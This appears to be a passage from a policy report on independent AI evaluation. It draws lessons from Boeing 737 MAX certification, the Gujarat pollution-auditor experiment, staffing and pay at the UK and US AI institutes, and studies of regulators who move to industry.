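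In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the plane's tail surface at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who approved the request did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

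Only some of this broke the rules. Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result, and the representatives often had no duty to pass on what they knew. An AI regulator could have the same problem. The European Commission can demand documents from a developer, but unless the developer has to report a worrying internal test, officials would need to know to ask about it.

### Experts whom managers overruled

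The representatives who acted for the FAA were Boeing employees. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

In November 2011 the inspector general reported that the programme had significantly reduced the FAA's role in approving the people who acted on its behalf, and that some FAA offices were not dealing effectively with those who performed poorly. In 2015 he found that the FAA had no thorough way to work out how many oversight staff it needed, and that its inspectors often recorded paperwork errors instead of problems that could disable a critical system. The FAA opened a division to manage its company representatives in July 2017, four months after it approved the 737 MAX.

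FAA technical experts objected to the protection of rudder cables on Boeing's 737 MAX and to the lightning protection on its 787, but FAA managers sided with the company. In a draft survey from February 2020, 56% of employees in the certification service thought there was too much outside influence on the agency and that it was affecting safety. An AI institute with excellent evaluators could fail in the same way if managers can quietly set aside their findings. Requiring managers to explain such decisions in writing would at least give legislators a record to examine.

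Nor did the FAA's penalties cost Boeing much. In December 2015, the two settled 13 enforcement cases and investigations, covering matters such as badly shaped fasteners and tools left inside aircraft. Boeing paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. Boeing's gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion, so the initial payment came to

$12 million ÷ $20 billion × 365 × 24 ≈ 5 hours

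of that year's gross profit. By June 2019 Boeing had reportedly missed some of its obligations, and the FAA had not collected any of the additional money.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can operate a safety-critical function without a command from the crew, a requirement that would have covered MCAS. The FAA has to approve each new member of a company's certification unit. It also can't delegate decisions about critical design features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. The Act makes it illegal for a supervisor to interfere with a unit member's work.

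The results so far are mixed. An expert panel that the Act created reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that gave managers fewer chances to interfere. The panel thought managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough decisions. A month earlier, the cover over an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not refitted its bolts. That was a manufacturing failure, so it is little evidence about the new rules for approving designs. Manufacturers bring out new airliners so rarely that it may take many years to tell whether those rules work.

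### Paying the auditor from a common pool

Gujarat's pollution auditors worked for firms separate from the plants they inspected, which should have made them more independent than Boeing's employees. Since 1996 the state had required certain highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's pollution in three seasons and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict because the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could ban an auditor for filing false reports, and a plant could not use the same firm for more than three years in a row.

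*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors' reports on factory pollution were unreliable. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% were over it. Of the auditors' particle readings, 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where they would show compliance without attracting attention. Only 19% of the independent measurements were in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

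The low price of audits helps explain this. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently didn't take the measurements at all.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool the researchers had raised. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

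In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. They took each auditor's readings, subtracted the colleges' readings, and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the colleges' readings normally varied. This put different pollutants on a common scale. They averaged the water and air results separately and then took the average of the two, so an auditor who matched the colleges exactly scored zero. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500. The average fee was

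0.25 × 35,000 + 0.25 × 40,000 + 0.5 × 52,500 = 45,000 rupees,

so rewarding accuracy cost no more than the flat fee.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't be due only to better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants in the comparison group. A few very dirty comparison plants account for part of that difference, and limiting the most extreme readings cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit barely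 changed.

Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, where the regulator was most likely to act on an honest audit. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time when pollution was under one and a half times the limit.

### Which change did the work?

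Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show what any one of them would have done alone. The sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some of the changes would fail alone. If auditors were paid from a central pool but plants still chose them, plants could keep looking for a lenient one. If auditors earned more but nobody repeated their measurements, they could take the extra money without doing better work. Repeating measurements would do little if auditors could still get more work by being known as lenient.

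The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. When pay for accuracy began at the start of the second year, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. The incentive may have had its own effect, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants outside the new system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check them there too.

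The Gujarat study therefore doesn't prove that changing who pays is enough. It offers even less support for only banning fees that depend on the result, as Illinois and California do, because a plant in Gujarat could hire a different auditor the next year.

Credit ratings also provide some evidence on how it matters who pays the assessor. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The agencies were not randomly assigned, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap, but the result is consistent with the findings from Gujarat.

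The Gujarat experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that over time the people repeating the measurements might start colluding with the auditors. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

### When delegation held

| | Who picks the checker? | Who pays? | Does anyone repeat a sample of the work? |
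|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, with a reduced role for the FAA | Boeing | The FAA reviewed some work but often recorded paperwork errors |
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Very little oversight |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Yes, 20% of readings |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | No provision for it |
| EU, Article 92 | The European Commission | The European Commission | No rule requires it |

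In Gujarat, delegated inspection worked when the audited company neither chose nor paid the auditor and someone else repeated part of the auditor's work. The Commission meets the first condition when it appoints an outside expert to evaluate a model. Illinois meets neither condition. It could come closer to meeting both without hiring many people if it collected the audit fees, assigned the auditors and commissioned a second evaluator to repeat some of their tests.

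The Gujarat colleges held licences for a different class of plant, so they never competed for the clients whose audits they checked. AISI and CAISI don't sell audits, so they would be suitable second evaluators for AI models. A private evaluator that hopes to win the same client next year would be a poor choice for this role.

How much skill a regulator needs depends on what it is checking. Gujarat's regulator could rely on the colleges because measuring pollution is routine, and it contributed a willingness to punish. The FAA had a harder job with MCAS, one much closer to AI evaluation. No legal limit existed for new software that takes control from a pilot, so officials needed to understand the design well enough to question Boeing's assumptions, and they needed managers who would support them when they did.

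### Where the comparison with AI weakens

AI has no equivalent of a legal limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre. The colleges' checks were informative because both sides measured the same pollutants at the same point in the plant with the same technology. Two competent teams can get different scores from the same AI model because one is better at drawing out its abilities, so a gap between their results may reflect skill or effort rather than dishonesty. AI auditors paid to match a second team could also learn to copy its methods and miss the same flaws.

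There are also far fewer companies to audit. A team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year, with three visits to each and about seven pollutants to measure. If the colleges repeated 20% of its readings, they would have

15 × 3 × 7 × 0.2 = 63

comparisons a year, enough to tell a careless team from an unlucky one. An AI auditor with two clients a year would have one whole audit repeated every two and a half years on average. Officials could get more evidence by repeating a sample of the individual tests within each audit. But they could not do much random assignment with three or four qualified auditors, especially if independence rules excluded one or two of them.

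Duflo and colleagues suggest that a market with few audit firms may give each firm more reason to protect its reputation, but they add that recent American experience shows this isn't enough without a regulator. They also think it could make sense to assign auditors for longer than a year where a client's affairs take time to learn. Longer assignments would suit AI developers, whose systems are far more complicated than a textile plant's chimney. They would also give auditor and client more time to grow close, which would make it more important to repeat some of the tests.

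Finally, an AI model may change more in the two weeks after an audit than a factory would. A developer could keep an exact copy of each version an auditor tests, including its settings and safeguards, so that a second team can examine the same thing. But the copy would not show whether the audit still applies to the model customers are using. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Such a rule might have helped the FAA in March 2016, when it let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual based on a version of the system that Boeing had just replaced.

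## Whether public evaluation draws staff from capabilities research

Public institutes and AI companies compete for many of the same people, so some observers expect public evaluation to slow AI development through hiring alone. This expectation depends on three claims: public institutes recruit from capabilities teams, the recruits would otherwise have stayed in capabilities work, and development slows when they leave.

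Whether a public institute hires capabilities researchers does not settle whether it slows a company's research. The institute might hire someone who was about to leave for a university anyway, or someone who would have stayed but whom the company replaces within a month. A company might also slow down because it lost a safety researcher whose methods its other engineers relied on, even if no capabilities researcher left.

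### Where the evaluators came from

The AI Security Institute describes its technical staff as having experience in industry, academic and non-profit labs, but gives no breakdown. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration's AI policy, puts CAISI's staff at 20 to 30 in its paper *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. It says most are computer scientists, engineers and machine learning experts who have worked at frontier AI companies, universities and startups. A job at a frontier company can mean capabilities research, safety research or policy, so neither description shows whether staff came from capabilities research.

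The careers of eleven well-known people who have led, advised or worked at AISI or CAISI give a rough picture:

| Background | People | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Geoffrey Irving (Google DeepMind), Paul Christiano (OpenAI, then a non-profit) | 2 |
| Governance work at an AI company | Jade Leung (OpenAI) | 1 |
| Research at AI companies, type uncertain | Collin Burns (OpenAI, Anthropic) | 1 |
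| Universities | Chris Summerfield (Oxford), Xander Davies (Harvard), Arvind Raman (Purdue) | 3 |
| Government | Adam Beaumont (GCHQ), Chris Fall (US Energy Department), Nitarshan Rajkumar (UK technology department) | 3 |
| Investment | Ian Hogarth | 1 |

None of these four people clearly came from capabilities work. Irving was a safety researcher at Google DeepMind when AISI recruited him, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024). Leung led OpenAI's governance team. Christiano, whom Transformer describes as CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. He left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where METR began, so CAISI did not recruit him directly from OpenAI. Burns's background is less clear, because news reports call him a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic without saying what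 he worked on, although his best-known research is on alignment.

Several of the others had spent years in public service or universities. Beaumont had worked in government since 2007, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reports that Rajkumar, one of AISI's founders, had been a policy adviser to the technology department. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, Raman was dean of engineering at Purdue before he joined the Commerce Department.

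This count has serious limits. Six of the eleven came to direct, chair or help set up an institute, and the table leaves out nearly all of AISI's more than 100 technical staff. It also includes nobody from the EU's AI Office. Even if the eleven were a random sample, finding no capabilities researchers among them would not prove that there were few in the institutes. If 24% of all staff had come from capabilities work, a random sample of eleven would miss every one of them with probability

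0.76¹¹ ≈ 5%.

The institutes could answer the question properly by publishing how many technical recruits came from each kind of work, without naming anyone.

### What they would otherwise have done

In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving recalls that when he left DeepMind, he believed he was setting aside technical safety research, most of which he thought fit better inside an AI company. So if he had stayed in industry, he would probably have kept working on safety. His move to AISI therefore took a researcher from DeepMind's safety work and affected its capabilities research at most indirectly.

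Davies, by contrast, went to AISI after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, according to the New York Times. The table lists him under universities, but he might otherwise have gone into capabilities work. A count of previous employers misses young recruits like him, who choose an institute over a company at the start of their careers.

The best general evidence is about what these people believe. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay from early 2025, says that most of the institute's staff worried about catastrophic risks from AI. It also says that nearly all of them were recent hires who could have lost their jobs when a White House memo suggested that agencies consider firing probationary staff, though this did not happen. The essay is one observer's impression, not a survey. People with such worries are probably less likely than other engineers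 to choose capabilities work, but some do, and an employer can change what they work on. Irving wrote that most people at AI companies mean well but face constant market pressure to put speed before caution.

The New York Times reports that many of AISI's staff turned down or left multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. The article doesn't say what the jobs were, so some may have been in safety rather than capabilities research. Some staff called their time at AISI a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. An engineer who joins for two years and then goes to a developer has only delayed a career in industry.

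### Pay and shares

The pay gap is large on both sides of the Atlantic. AISI's job advertisement *Sub Team Lead* offers £105,000 to £145,000, including a technical allowance, to someone who will run part of its red team. According to the New York Times, £145,000 is the most that anyone below the senior leaders can earn. America First Policy Institute gives the 2025 limits for US federal employees and a figure for the industry:

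| Job | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| AISI, leader of a red-team sub-team | £105,000–£145,000 (about $141,000–$195,000) |
| US federal employee on the ordinary scale, salary only | Up to $195,200 |
| The same employee, including bonuses | Up to $250,600 |
| Median software engineer in the AI industry | More than $500,000 |

The industry figure comes from Levels.fyi, which collects pay data from employees, and the think tank is campaigning for higher federal pay. But the figure is of the same order as the Federation of American Scientists' estimate that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the federal cap. The think tank also mentions a reported $1.5 billion package at Meta, which is weak evidence of what ordinary researchers earn.

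Someone who left a $500,000 job to spend two years at AISI on its highest ordinary salary would give up

2 × ($500,000 − $195,000) = $610,000

before tax. The cost in shares can be much higher. Americans who join the government may have to sell most of their holdings in technology companies. In Britain, Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined AISI, to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 it was expected to reach $900 billion, 225 times as much. A $10,000 stake at the first valuation would be worth up to $2.25 million at the second, less the effect of any new shares the company had issued.

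Researchers who leave a company can also lose their unvested shares. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, told Axios that he had left two months before his equity would have vested. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November, which Fortune valued at $81 billion in a headline, could eventually make recruitment easier for governments. Employees who have sold their shares have less to lose by moving to a public institute, and some may no longer need a high salary.

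Pay caps don't explain why AISI is so much larger than CAISI. AISI's ordinary cap of £145,000 (about $195,000) is almost the same as the basic American cap of $195,200, yet AISI has more than three times as many staff. Its cap may compare better with other engineering salaries in London than the American cap does with salaries in San Francisco. AISI also has several times CAISI's budget, and a higher pay cap would not help an institute that can't afford more people.

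Low pay also affects who applies, which is partly why public evaluation draws few staff from capabilities research today. An engineer who accepts less than half the industry salary probably cares a great deal about safety or public service, and such a person is less likely to have wanted a career in capabilities research. If governments matched company salaries, they would attract more people from capabilities teams.

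The effect on capabilities research also depends on how governments hire. The America First Policy Institute wants the US government to make more use of a scheme that borrows staff from universities, non-profits and federally funded laboratories, so these recruits would not come directly from a developer's capabilities team. It also wants CAISI to have preferential access to the Tech Force, a federal programme that hires technical specialists for one or two years. The programme received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month for 1,000 places. Many people will therefore consider working for a government salary, though expressing interest doesn't commit them to taking a job.

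The think tank also proposes a reserve of specialists who would keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. That is about half of a working year, so each reservist would take at most about half as much time from industry as a full-time recruit. But an evaluation centre that used reservists would have to keep them away from their own employers' models, and perhaps from rivals' models as well.

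### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Burns, who had most recently worked at Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Accounts of what happened next differ. MeriTalk, a trade publication, cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer says the White House stepped in four days into his tenure, and that observers attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards the company.

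The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, published a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall instead. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The article originally reported that Burns would leave CAISI, but was later corrected.

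The accounts are compatible on timing, because a new director may well spend his first days on onboarding, but they conflict over whether Burns ever held the post and who decided that he should go. The Post's version seems more likely, because Associated Press also wrote in November that the director was "hired and then fired within days", and the department had good reason to present an embarrassing reversal as a change of plan. However, the news organisations may have relied on some of the same sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

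A researcher who leaves a company for a public institute usually adds something to public testing, even if the company suffers. In this case, Anthropic lost Burns and public testing gained nothing, because CAISI did not get him. His experience may also discourage others from applying, because a researcher can give up a salary and shares and then lose the government job over a former employer. For a centre with 20 to 30 staff, losing a few applicants could matter more than any change in the pay scale.

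### Estimating the draw

A simple formula gives the share of capabilities researchers whom public institutes have displaced:

displaced share = evaluators × share hired from capabilities work × share who would have stayed ÷ capabilities researchers.

With 150 evaluators, of whom 20% came from capabilities work and 80% of those would have stayed, and 5,000 capabilities researchers, the result is

150 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 0.5%.

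Better figures can replace some of these invented inputs. AISI's technical staff and CAISI's staff together number about 130. The share who came from capabilities work is zero in the table of careers, or one in eleven (9%) if Burns counts. The earlier calculation suggests 24% as a high figure. There is little evidence on how many would otherwise have stayed in capabilities work, so the estimates below assume that all would have, which gives the largest possible draw. The number of capabilities researchers is still an assumption, and the last two columns show how much the estimates depend on it.

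| Share hired from capabilities work | People displaced | Share of 5,000 researchers | Share of 2,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 9% | 12 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 24% | 31 | 0.6% | 1.6% |

Thirty-one people would make up 5% of the world's capabilities researchers only if there were 620 in total. The leading developers together almost certainly employ many more than that.

The formula leaves out recruits like Davies who had never worked at a developer. A broader estimate would count everyone at the institutes who would otherwise be doing capabilities work. If that were half of all staff, the institutes would have drawn away 65 people, or 1.3% of 5,000.

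Losing 0.6% of researchers would probably slow progress by less than 0.6%. If progress were strictly proportional to the number of researchers, the loss would cost

0.006 × 365 ≈ 2 days

a year. In practice, colleagues take over some of the work, companies hire replacements, and a team with limited computing power can't run every experiment its members think of. METR estimated in November that AI had made Anthropic's research about 1.9 times as fast. Compared with a change of that size, the effect of public hiring on the average researcher is negligible.

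### Why a few people could matter more

The average is misleading if a small number of researchers produce much of the progress. Suppose that 50 of the 5,000 each contribute as much as 40 of their colleagues. The field's total output, measured in ordinary researchers, is

4,950 + 50 × 40 = 6,950.

If 12 ordinary researchers leave, output falls by about 0.2%. If three of those 12 belong to the top 50, the loss is

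(9 + 3 × 40) ÷ 6,950 ≈ 1.9%,

about eleven times as much. The same number of people has left in both cases, so a headcount can't tell them apart.

Public institutes recruit senior researchers. Irving had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining AISI, and when he announced he was leaving, he urged experienced research directors to apply for his job. But the senior recruits whose previous work is known came from safety or governance, so if their departure held a company back, it did so mainly in those areas.

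Safety research is also a much smaller field, so each departure takes a larger share of it. Two of the eleven people in the table were safety researchers. If the same proportion held for all 130 evaluators, about 24 would have come from safety research. In a field of 500 safety researchers, another invented figure, that is

24 ÷ 500 ≈ 5%,

compared with 0.2% of capabilities researchers if Burns counts as one. On these assumptions, public evaluation draws about 20 times as heavily on safety research, in proportion to its size, as on capabilities research.

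### Is the draw good or bad?

People who think AI is advancing too fast may welcome any loss of capabilities staff. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving argued that safety research was progressing too slowly relative to AI and needed more time. He wanted governments to understand the risks and help companies coordinate on safer choices, and did not propose hiring people away from developers to gain that time. A government's decisions can have a much larger effect than its recruitment. After a White House request, GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited release, although OpenAI could continue developing its next model in the meantime.

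Others see the draw as a disadvantage because it takes people from the teams that try to make the most advanced models safe. According to the New York Times, AISI's researchers don't receive information about how companies train their leading models. Someone who moves from a company to AISI may therefore no longer know how the models they hoped to make safer are trained. Irving accepts that some research is best done inside a company, including large-scale reinforcement learning and work that needs full access to a frontier model's internals.

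He has nonetheless become more positive about working elsewhere. He now thinks he was wrong to assume that most important safety research belonged inside AI companies, and he believes that company teams pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. If so, a researcher who moves to an institute may try something that no company would have tried. That benefit depends on the institute giving people freedom to do research, rather than using them only to repeat company tests.

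Irving also pointed out that technical safety work inside companies both makes AI safer and speeds up its progress. For example, Christiano and other safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way of getting AI systems to do what people want, and companies then used it to make chatbots much more useful. A company's AI development may therefore also slow a little when a safety researcher leaves. Irving thought that the safety benefits often justified the extra speed, but said he found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day".

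The draw may also reverse, since public institutes train people whom companies later want to hire. Irving recommends AISI to people early in their careers because its research leaders can mentor them while they do advanced technical work. Suppose that the 130 evaluators stay for an average of three years and that a quarter of those who leave go into capabilities research that they would not otherwise have done. The institutes would then supply

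130 ÷ 3 × 0.25 ≈ 11 people

a year. In little more than a year they would have sent as many people into capabilities work as the 12 they had displaced in the middle row of the table.

The known departures don't show whether public evaluation draws staff from capabilities research. Irving left AISI to start a non-profit for alignment research. Oliver Ilott, its founding director, was promoted within the technology department. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, left in February 2025. She later joined Anthropic in a non-research role. An opinion piece in openDemocracy criticises Anthropic for hiring both Rishi Sunak and Matt Clifford, whom Sunak had brought in to work on AI policy. Its complaint is about political access, which is separate from the loss of technical skill because neither man worked as an evaluator. Ordinary evaluators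 can change jobs without press coverage, so these cases reveal little about technical staff.

Evaluation methods can help capabilities research even if nobody changes jobs. A test that shows where an agent fails in a long task also shows its developer what to improve, and a developer can turn a realistic simulation into a training exercise. Any company can use Inspect, AISI's free software, to measure a new model's progress. AISI limits the risk by keeping its most sensitive tests private, and the European Commission can forbid developers from logging its tests for the same reason. Neither body can stop former staff from using what they learned about getting the best performance from a model.

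## What studies of other regulators found about staff who move to industry

An evaluator at AISI or CAISI who hopes to work for a frontier developer may already be testing that developer's models. Officials in many other agencies are in the same position, and there are two opposite predictions about how they behave. The capture view is that they are lenient with firms that might hire them. The skill view is that they are stricter, because firms want to hire people who know the rules and have shown they can enforce them effectively.

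To tell which view is right, researchers need to know which official made each decision, how strict it was and where the official later worked. Ideally, officials also receive their cases at random. Otherwise, an official may approve more cases from a future employer simply because those cases are stronger.

### Patent examiners

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, linked just over a million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Many examiners leave after a few years for the law firms that file applications on inventors' behalf. The patent office sends each application to a specialised unit, which assigns it to an examiner more or less at random.

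Patent examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms. The lower figure, which allows for differences between examiners and between firms, amounts to about 8.5 percentage points, compared with an overall grant rate of 63%.

Tabakovic and Wollmann also checked whether examiners might have liked a firm's work and then applied for a job there. They found that examiners who left for industry also favoured firms they might have joined. These examiners' grant rate was about 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer. They were also lenient towards firms near their old universities, where they tended to find jobs, while examiners who stayed at the patent office were not. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Patents granted to a future employer also received 21–27% fewer citations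 from later patents, which suggests that they were worse. These findings don't prove that anyone made an explicit deal, because an unspoken understanding would produce the same patterns.

### Lawyers at the SEC and federal prosecutors

The best-known evidence for the skill view comes from a study of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers measured each lawyer's toughness by the damages the SEC won, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

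SEC lawyers who left for private firms had won higher damages than other SEC lawyers, but their cases were no more or less likely to involve criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Lawyers whose next firm was at the 75th percentile for such work had won 28% more in damages than those whose next firm was in the middle of the range. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. But lawyers bound for such firms had weaker results on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff.

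The study covers only cases that the SEC filed, so it would miss an official who helped a future employer by not bringing a case. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made a similar point in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached court.

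A newer study of federal prosecutors supports the capture view. Miller and Curry's *From Prosecutor to Partner* (2026) found that prosecutors who left for private practice had been more lenient towards corporate defendants than those who stayed. The pattern was clearest in cases involving large law firms, which are the prosecutors' likely future employers.

### Banks and their regulators

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, studied the online CVs of about 34,000 current and former bank regulators and found that more of them left for industry when enforcement was intense. We would expect fewer to leave at those times if regulators traded leniency for jobs. The finding fits the skill view, because strict enforcement gives staff knowledge that banks will pay for. But the study compares states and years, so it can't show how any particular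 official treated a future employer. Lucca and colleagues also point out that, on the skill view, officials may favour needlessly complicated rules because they can later sell their knowledge of those rules.

Retention in bank regulation fell over two decades, which should worry anyone who runs an evaluation institute. About 88% of those who became regulators in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. The best-educated staff left soonest, and departures rose during economic booms.

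Hiring a former regulator may make a firm more careful. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied financial firms' appointments between 2001 and 2015. In the quarter after a firm hired someone from its own regulator, its firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average level. The firm also tended to reduce its debt relative to its assets. They found little sign of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before and after the appointment. They could see only public enforcement, though, and concluded merely that if firms and regulators were trading favours, it was "not flagrant".

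A firm can also use an official's knowledge at the public's expense. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio (2025) examined the careers of 420,153 people in top jobs at 12,869 firms. A firm was more likely to win government contracts after it appointed someone who had left an agency within the previous two years, which Emery and Faccio attribute to the official's knowledge. But the simpler contracts signed after such appointments were more likely to need renegotiation, at extra cost to the government.

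### Officials who hold down their own pay

Most of these studies identify officials who move to industry only after they have left. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) detects the incentive to move while officials still work for the government. US law bars senior officials from contacting their former agency on anyone else's behalf for a year after they leave. Officials count as senior if their basic salary reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Those who may want to move to industry therefore have a reason to earn slightly less than the threshold.

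Payroll records for 22 million federal employees show that many accept lower pay to stay below the salary threshold that triggers post-employment restrictions. In 33 agencies, an unusual number of salaries sat just below this threshold. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 49% of the staff in those agencies responded to the incentive, giving up $6,400 a year on average. A draft from three months earlier put these figures at 31% and $11,000, so we can be more confident that the effect exists than about how large it is.

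The SEC was exempt from the one-year bar until 2013, and salaries there began to cluster below the threshold only from 2014. Once the bar applied, SEC lawyers who earned more than the threshold increased their enforcement activity, which suggests that the prospect of an outside job had been holding them back. This result and the finding that departing SEC lawyers were tougher can both be true, because this study counts enforcement activity and the other measures results in cases already filed. A lawyer could bring fewer cases and still fight hard in each.

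### Why the results differ

| Officials | Possible employers | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | Law firms that file applications | Patents granted | More lenient to future employers |
| SEC lawyers | Law firms that defend clients | Outcomes of civil cases already filed | Tougher if they later left for specialist firms |
| Federal prosecutors | Law firms that defend companies | Treatment of corporate defendants | More lenient if they later left |
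| Bank regulators | Banks and other private employers | Departures when enforcement was intense | More departures |
| Staff of 33 federal agencies | Regulated industries | Rules and enforcement actions | Fewer of both |

One reason for the conflict is that the studies make different comparisons. Tabakovic and Wollmann compare how the same examiner treated different firms, while deHaan and colleagues mostly compare one lawyer with another. An official can be strict in general and lenient to one firm. Suppose that most examiners approve 65% of applications, but one of them approves 60% from ordinary firms and 75% from a future employer, which submits a tenth of the total. That examiner's overall rate is

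0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 75% = 61.5%,

which looks stricter than average and hides the favouritism.

Who can see the decision also matters. An SEC lawyer works in court against opponents who may later want to hire a formidable adversary. A patent examiner's decisions all go to a supervisor for review, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this review as mostly a rubber stamp. Prosecutors do both visible and less visible work. Miller and Curry cite a federal judge, Jed Rakoff, who believes that the career benefits of convicting a prominent executive outweigh any incentive to be lenient for the sake of a later job in industry. Settling with a company brings less glory and lets a prosecutor seem reasonable to a future employer. The same prosecutor could therefore be tough on executives and lenient with their companies.

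Researchers can measure strictness only where agencies keep usable records. Grants and damages are easy to count, but agencies leave little record of investigations they didn't open, so the studies probably underestimate this kind of leniency.

### An evaluator with four possible employers

A patent examiner deals with many law firms and may seldom see the one that later hires them. If an AI evaluator has four possible employers and tests their models equally often, a quarter of the work concerns the company that later hires them, and the rest concerns companies that might have. Patent examiners favoured firms that might have hired them as well as the firm that did, so an AI evaluator could be lenient towards the whole industry.

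The pay gap is also larger for AI evaluators than for patent examiners. A patent examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, and one with a law degree can start in private practice on up to $160,000. An evaluator paid $195,000 could earn more than $500,000 at an AI company.

Evaluators at AISI and CAISI have less to offer in return for a job, because neither institute can fine a developer or block a release. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found salaries clustering below the threshold mainly in agencies with broad powers. The clustering grew by 6–10% in agencies that the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act required to write new financial rules. By that logic, staff at the EU's AI Office face more temptation than staff at AISI, and giving AISI legal powers would increase theirs.

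Whether the prospect of an industry job makes an evaluator stricter or more lenient probably depends on the task. Red teaming resembles the SEC lawyer's work in court, because an attack clearly succeeds or fails and a developer has good reason to hire the person who found one that works. Evaluators have more room to be lenient when they decide how long to keep trying, whether an ambiguous result counts and how to word a conclusion. A report that a team found no serious flaw reads the same whether the team worked hard for two weeks or gave up after two days. An institute worried about capture should therefore check its reassuring results most carefully.

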